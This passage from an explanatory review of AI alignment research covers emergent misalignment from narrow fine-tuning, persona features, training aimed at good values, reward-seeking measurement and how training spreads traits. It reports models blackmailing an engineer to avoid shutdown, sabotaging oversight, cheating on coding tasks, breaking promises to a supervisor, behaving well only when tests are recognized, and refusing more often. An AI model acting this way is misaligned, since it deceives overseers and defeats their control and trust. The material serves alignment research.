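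These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, with little opportunity to act. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the gap between knowing and doing widens sharply when models work as autonomous agents. In stress tests, models that had scored well on moral judgement sometimes acted destructively when their goals conflicted or others pressured them.

### Byrnes on supervision and autonomy

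Byrnes also uses autonomy to try to reconcile the two sides. He thinks which side is right depends largely on how much the AI acts and learns without people checking each step. He considers three reasons for optimism even if AI systems become capable of open-ended discovery.

People might stay involved in every discovery, giving their opinion of each new option they and an AI find together. Byrnes thinks many optimists imagine this because people were using language models that way when he wrote, in January 2025. He doesn't expect it to last, since people will eventually build systems that can select good ideas and build on them without a partner. He also criticizes plans to make such systems safe by having AI speed up safety research tenfold, because he thinks only an AI that had already passed the dangerous transition could help that much. Claude overtook Alpöge on the Riemann proof, which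 suggests how a partner's role can shrink.

The AI's good motives might instead survive while it works alone, so that it uses its creativity on the problem it was given, such as designing a protein, rather than on finding strange new ways to satisfy its own drives. Byrnes asks how developers would ensure this. Soares has argued that open-ended discovery requires an AI to think about its own thinking, which leads it to reconsider its goals. Byrnes isn't sure about that. He thinks letting the AI work alone isn't safe by default, but he doesn't consider the problem hopeless.

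He also worries that an obedient AI wouldn't be enough. To stop the dangerous virus research, an AI might have to persuade the officials who fund it, and an AI that can persuade people of the truth could also mislead them. It would need good judgement of its own, which it couldn't get just by learning what the officials prefer. The argument that AI will understand and follow human preferences therefore doesn't help when the preferences themselves are dangerous.

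Lastly, AI developers might do better than Ev, who never managed to make her humans want to spread their genes. Developers can look inside a network, supervise it after training and perhaps make a concept it has learned into its explicit goal. Byrnes says only that such plans aren't completely certain to cause human extinction. The chosen goal would have to survive repeated rounds of new ideas without correction, and there is no historical example of anyone making a learned concept a permanent goal. He leans towards pessimism but admits he doesn't know.

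Byrnes also mentions what he calls a cop-out, in which developers would try to give AI systems social and moral drives somewhat like ours, then accept whatever those systems came to want after learning and reflection. Most people are similarly content to leave the future to the next generation without knowing what it will choose to do. Byrnes thinks developers could try to build such AI systems, but he doesn't think existing training methods would produce them by default.

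## What fine-tuning experiments show about how values spread in language models

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a language model trained into one bad habit can develop others, which suggests that learned goals can extend beyond situations like those in training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The resulting model sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that they found misaligned behavior in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a wider set of 48.

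Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on nearly identical flawed code, but presented it as material for a security course, and the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. The flaws therefore can't have caused the misbehaviour alone. The course framing changed what the answers implied about their writer's intentions.

The effect also occurs outside code. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to each. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of these fields made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct ones didn't. Asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong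 answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was affected about as much, so the fine-tuning did more than weaken that training.

Wang and colleagues got the same result when they used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. A reward is only a number, so it carries much less information than a written example, which reveals a lot about the kind of person who might have written it. They therefore concluded that broad misalignment must be easy for training to produce, perhaps because the model already represents it. However, a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight without becoming misaligned in general.

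### The persona account

In pretraining, a language model learns to write like many different kinds of people. According to the persona account, later training selects one of these characters, the helpful assistant, and fine-tuning on bad answers shifts the model towards a different one. The change spreads to other questions because the model answers them all as the same character.

Suppose a model initially assigns odds of 999 to 1 that its character is careful rather than reckless, and a reckless character is twice as likely as a careful one to write each flawed answer. After 10 flawed answers the odds are about even, and after 20 they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the reckless character. If the user had asked for flawed code to teach a course, a careful character would have been just as likely to supply it, so the odds would not have changed.

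Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal state into features, each active on only some inputs. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad answers, then added each one to the original model's internal state, a method called steering. Ten had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest, which they named the toxic persona, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the fine-tuned models' misbehaviour. References to a "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models that had learned from rewards for wrong answers.

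After fine-tuning on insecure code, 200 benign examples were enough to remove the measured misalignment, and good examples from an unrelated field could work too. This is hard to explain by counting evidence as in the example above, because 200 good answers can't outweigh 6,000 bad ones. But gradient descent changes a model less and less once it predicts its examples well, so the last few thousand bad answers may have added little, and the newest examples have the most influence on what the model does next.

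### Removing and adding a persona

Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists before any bad fine-tuning, using the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model read the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Any difference in the model's internal state therefore had to come from the description. Nadaf collected these differences in four unrelated fields, including code and sports. In each field, they lay mostly along a few directions, called a persona subspace, and the four subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

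Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the persona subspace from its internal state at every step. This reduced the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model, which had not been fine-tuned on the bad advice, produced misaligned answers at a rate that rose with the amount added, up to 45.4%.

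Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice itself, and the share of its answers that followed this narrow lesson fell from about 90% to zero. Giving reckless advice in one field may already be part of being a reckless character, leaving no separate lesson for the model to keep. The experiment therefore supports the idea that the persona produces the misbehaviour, but it doesn't give developers a way to teach a narrow skill without its side effects. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, about two thirds of the misalignment remained.

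The contrast that best supports the persona account, between flawed code presented as course material and flawed code with no excuse, may be weak or absent in smaller models. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen on both versions, the version without an excuse produced misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the course version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The expected difference appeared only in the direction of the first training step, and it was small.

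Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the feature search in four open models. Fine-tuning on harmful medical, legal or security advice made between 17% and 35% of their answers misaligned. Steering the largest model, Gemma 3 27B, with a single feature made 62% of its answers misaligned. This feature normally responds to requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect on the other three models. Only about a fifth of the features that looked relevant caused misalignment, and those produced different kinds of bad behaviour. One led to fantasies of being worshipped, and another to rigid rules about how men and women should behave. So the models may contain several bad characters that training can bring out.

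Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for the text that most strongly activated these features, and found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but it did occur after fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material. This may be because training on stories about villains mostly changes the model's information about villains, while training on answers in a villain's voice changes how the model itself answers. The researchers couldn't rule out that the model-written phrasing was responsible instead.

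### Persona-model collapse

Costa and Vicente (2026) argue in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that bad fine-tuning both switches a model's character and damages its ability to represent characters. To test this, they had models play 100 different people and rate 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5, ten times each.

GPT-4o gave one of the two extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning on insecure code and 73% of the time afterward. Its answers also became less stable, so the same character might strongly agree with a statement on one attempt and strongly disagree on another. Simply becoming more villainous would not easily explain why the model played a mild-mannered person so erratically. In Qwen3, another of the models, the internal states for 1,000 characters also varied in fewer ways after fine-tuning on insecure code.

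But fine-tuning on harmless data did some of the same damage. GPT-4o gave extreme ratings 48% of the time after training on secure code. Across four models, a measure of stability fell by an average of 60% after training on secure code and 75% after insecure code. Much of the collapse may be an ordinary side effect of fine-tuning on a narrow task. Costa and Vicente don't present collapse as a replacement for the persona account, and both changes could happen together.

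### Values that changed while knowledge did not

The same experiments measured values and knowledge in the same models after the same training, which few studies do. Another model scored the answers to open-ended questions for alignment, from 0 to 100:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
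| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

None of the four models scored detectably lower on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Costa and Vicente used only 228 of its questions, so they could have missed a drop of two or three percentage points, but not one as large as the fall in alignment.

The bad values generalized extremely well, from Python code to opinions about dictators, so this asymmetry between values and knowledge is different from the claim that goals fail to generalize. A few thousand examples of insecure code were enough to displace the models' earlier good values. Their knowledge survived, probably because nothing in the code contradicted what they knew about history or chemistry, while all of it was evidence against a careful character. Fine-tuning on thousands of false statements about chemistry might well have damaged their knowledge of chemistry.

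### Training that aims at good values

Since bad values can spread from one narrow field, good ones might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of an ordinary reinforcement-learning mixture with difficult conversations, and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They compared the resulting model with one given the same amount of training on the ordinary mixture alone.

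The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests that others had built independently, and significantly worse on three. Its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. When the added conversations were all about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Training on the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness produced no significant improvement, so the gains depended on the reward and not only on the subject of the conversations.

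The model trained on the full set of traits scored 76.2% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 71.5% for the baseline, and 30.5% on a software engineering test, compared with 23.4%. These results are evidence against the idea that training for good values must reduce capability. They are also the best evidence so far that intended values can carry over to tasks very different from those used in training.

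Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. The model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%. But it did better on 19 of 20 tests even when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused. A bigger concern is that models may behave better when they recognize a test. On 16 tests built from real users' conversations, the average gain was only 3.6 points, though the model improved on 14 of them.

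### When good behaviour stayed local

Good behaviour that a model learns in training can fail to spread to new situations. In one kind of test of Anthropic's Claude, the model works on its own in a fictional company, using tools such as email, and discovers that it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Claude 4 sometimes did so. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced this mainly to a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. Claude could use the tools well enough to carry out the blackmail, but the values it showed in conversation hadn't fully carried over to working with them. This is close to what one would expect if capabilities generalize further than alignment.

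One possible explanation is the persona account. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and does what it expects an AI in such a story to do. In a test about sabotaging research, Claude behaved much worse when the prompt gave the AI a different name. If the training attached good values to a character called Claude, those values would carry over to new situations only while the model kept playing that character.

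The obvious remedy was to train on similar temptations. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

| Fine-tuning data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of not giving in to similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more discussion of ethics in the answers | 30 million | about 3% |
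| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the examples in the second row barely helped, even though every one showed the right behaviour. An assistant that doesn't blackmail anyone might be principled, or might just not have thought of it, and the example doesn't show which. Answers that explain the choice rule out more of the possible reasons. Giving the explanation is like telling the warehouse robot that the dock matters and the wall doesn't, without having to move the dock.

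The advice data worked as well with about one twenty-eighth of the tokens, even though in those conversations the user faced the dilemma and Claude had no tools. It also gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit of misbehaviour. Training on temptations like those in the test improved behaviour in other situations much less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this kind of training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the blackmail test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have it.

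Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written description of the character it wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though it included no examples of resisting blackmail. By contrast, the villain stories that Vetter and colleagues collected mostly didn't change behaviour. Unlike those stories, Anthropic's documents were written by a language model, were about AIs, and were used in training before the model learned to hold conversations.

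What a model has read can also determine what it learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models had identical fine-tuning but learned different values because they had previously read documents about different sets of principles. This is another case of underdetermination, since the fine-tuning examples fitted both sets of values and the documents determined which one each model learned. Unlike the designers of a game-playing agent, developers of language models can influence which values a model learns by describing in words what they want.

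Starting value training earlier may also help. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes training a model towards a constitution from the start of pretraining. The model followed the constitution better and ranked values differently in moral dilemmas the training had not targeted. The different ranking shows that the effects of training spread, though not necessarily in the way the developers wanted. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes a more systematic approach, in which developers train a model on one value at a time and record how its adherence to every other value changes. They could use these records to check for both intended and unwanted effects.

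### Whether good values survive later training

Developers often continue training a model after teaching it good values, and some of the later rewards will be wrong. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a small open model to follow a constitution, using documents, examples and rewards. The model kept its scores on scientific knowledge and instruction following. It followed the constitution in most respects but didn't improve on every alignment test. On a test of harmful actions as an agent, two of the three trained versions did somewhat worse than the model did before this training.

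The researchers then rewarded the model for breaking its rules, either by answering harmful requests disguised in a particular way or by cheating on coding tasks. It learned to do both. The earlier training slowed the first kind of rule-breaking, but by the end the model was nearly as bad as one without a constitution. It kept some of its good behaviour in situations unlike the new training. For example, it cheated less on short written tasks.

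Before giving a harmful answer, the model usually argued that its rules didn't cover the request. The original model, after training with the same rewards, did this much less often and tended to treat the request as a routine problem. The first model still reasoned about its constitution, but now used that reasoning to justify the rewarded behaviour. This looks much like the gap between knowing the right answer and acting on it, except that here the rewards had produced the gap.

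Khursheed and colleagues also compared constitutions that gave reasons for their rules with one that gave none, and found little difference. Their reasons were of a different kind from Anthropic's, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. One of their constitutions based all its rules on loyalty to America, which does little to explain why harm is bad.

Jagadeesh and colleagues took an OpenAI model that had been rewarded for good traits during reinforcement learning and fine-tuned it on bad medical advice, which normally causes emergent misalignment. Its health advice got worse, but its score on general questions about alignment fell by only 0.07, compared with 0.46 for a model that had not been through reinforcement learning. The comparison model had missed all of the reinforcement learning, not just the part that rewarded good traits, so the researchers couldn't tell which part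 had made the difference.

### Models that aim at the grader's approval

A model that had learned to seek reward from graders, meaning any automated processes that score a model's output, could also do well on dozens of alignment tests. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They compare this to the agent that ran past the coin. Here the proxy goal is the reward process itself, and it matches the intended goal wherever the grader rewards what the developers want.

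To tell the two goals apart, they changed what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned one copy on invented articles and papers according to which the grader likes one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy got the same kind of documents with the preferences swapped. The measure of reward-seeking is

gap = (rate of a style when the grader likes it) − (rate of the same style when the other party likes it)

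A model that ignores both parties has a gap near zero, and one that serves the users has a negative gap. The researchers trained these beliefs into the model because a model that reads about a grader in its prompt may suspect it is being tested and answer accordingly.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow over the run, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

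A test of honesty gave a more worrying result. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish its task without it. One copy had learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. Early in the run, the two copies broke their promise 40% and 24% of the time. Late in the run, the rates were 87% and 9%, and the gap had grown from 16 points to 78. The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before reading any of the documents, so only the belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour.

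Alex Turner argued that a reward shapes how an AI thinks and need not become its goal. These results show that a model's honesty can come to depend on its beliefs about reward, which is the outcome that worried Turner's critics. They don't show that o3 wanted reward for its own sake, since the measure doesn't distinguish that from seeking approval for some other purpose. Training that directly rewards cheating can make this dependence worse. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) reports that the gap on one coding style was 86 points in a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A similar version of Kimi K2.5 changed far less.

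The effect doesn't appear in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji described trying to repeat the experiment on versions of OLMo-3 from before and after its reinforcement learning. OLMo-3 did not become more reward-seeking. This was one person's course project, but it is a reason not to assume that the o3 trend holds for models in general.

Capability scores are poor indicators of such changes. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models in four test environments learned shortcuts, such as appearing safe only when the situation looked like a test. In some cases, their ordinary performance stayed the same or improved as the shortcuts became more common.

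### How training spreads a trait that nobody rewarded

Training can make a trait more common even if no grader is looking for it, as long as answers with the trait tend to score higher. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If each answer becomes more or less common in proportion to its reward, then

change in trait = Cov(trait, reward) / average reward

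Suppose 20% of a model's answers include reasoning about what the grader wants. Those answers score 0.7 on average and the others score 0.5, so the overall average is 0.54. The covariance between the trait and the score is 0.2 × 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.032, and dividing by 0.54 gives an increase of about 6 percentage points, to 26%. If the scores stay the same, the trait appears in 88% of answers after ten rounds. A trait that never appears can't spread, however useful it would be. In a test where the researchers made a trait correlate with good answers but left it out of the reward, the equation tracked the trait's rise closely.

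In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues published a more detailed framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It separates the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to explore one such pressure, the variety of the training. Its hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, with enough variety, reward-seeking comes to dominate even if it is very rare at the start.

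Suppose a model trains for 1,000 rounds, divided equally among 10 environments. A habit that helps in only one environment gets 100 rounds of reinforcement, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can get all 1,000. With 100 environments, each such single-environment habit gets only 10 rounds.

This makes training on more varied situations, which worked for the coin, a less reliable fix. A model that correctly predicts its grader still scores well when the tasks change, so more variety can remove narrow proxies while strengthening the proxy of satisfying the grader.

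Sincerely trying to do what the developers intend also works in many environments, so training on varied environments should favour it too. If this disposition and reward-seeking earn the same reward, then by the Price equation the ratio between them does not change, and whichever was more common before reinforcement learning stays more common. That is a good reason to teach a model its values beforehand. But graders make mistakes, and each mistake gives reward-seeking a small advantage. If the advantage is 1% per round, the odds in favour of reward-seeking grow 2.7 times in 100 rounds and about 145 times in 500.
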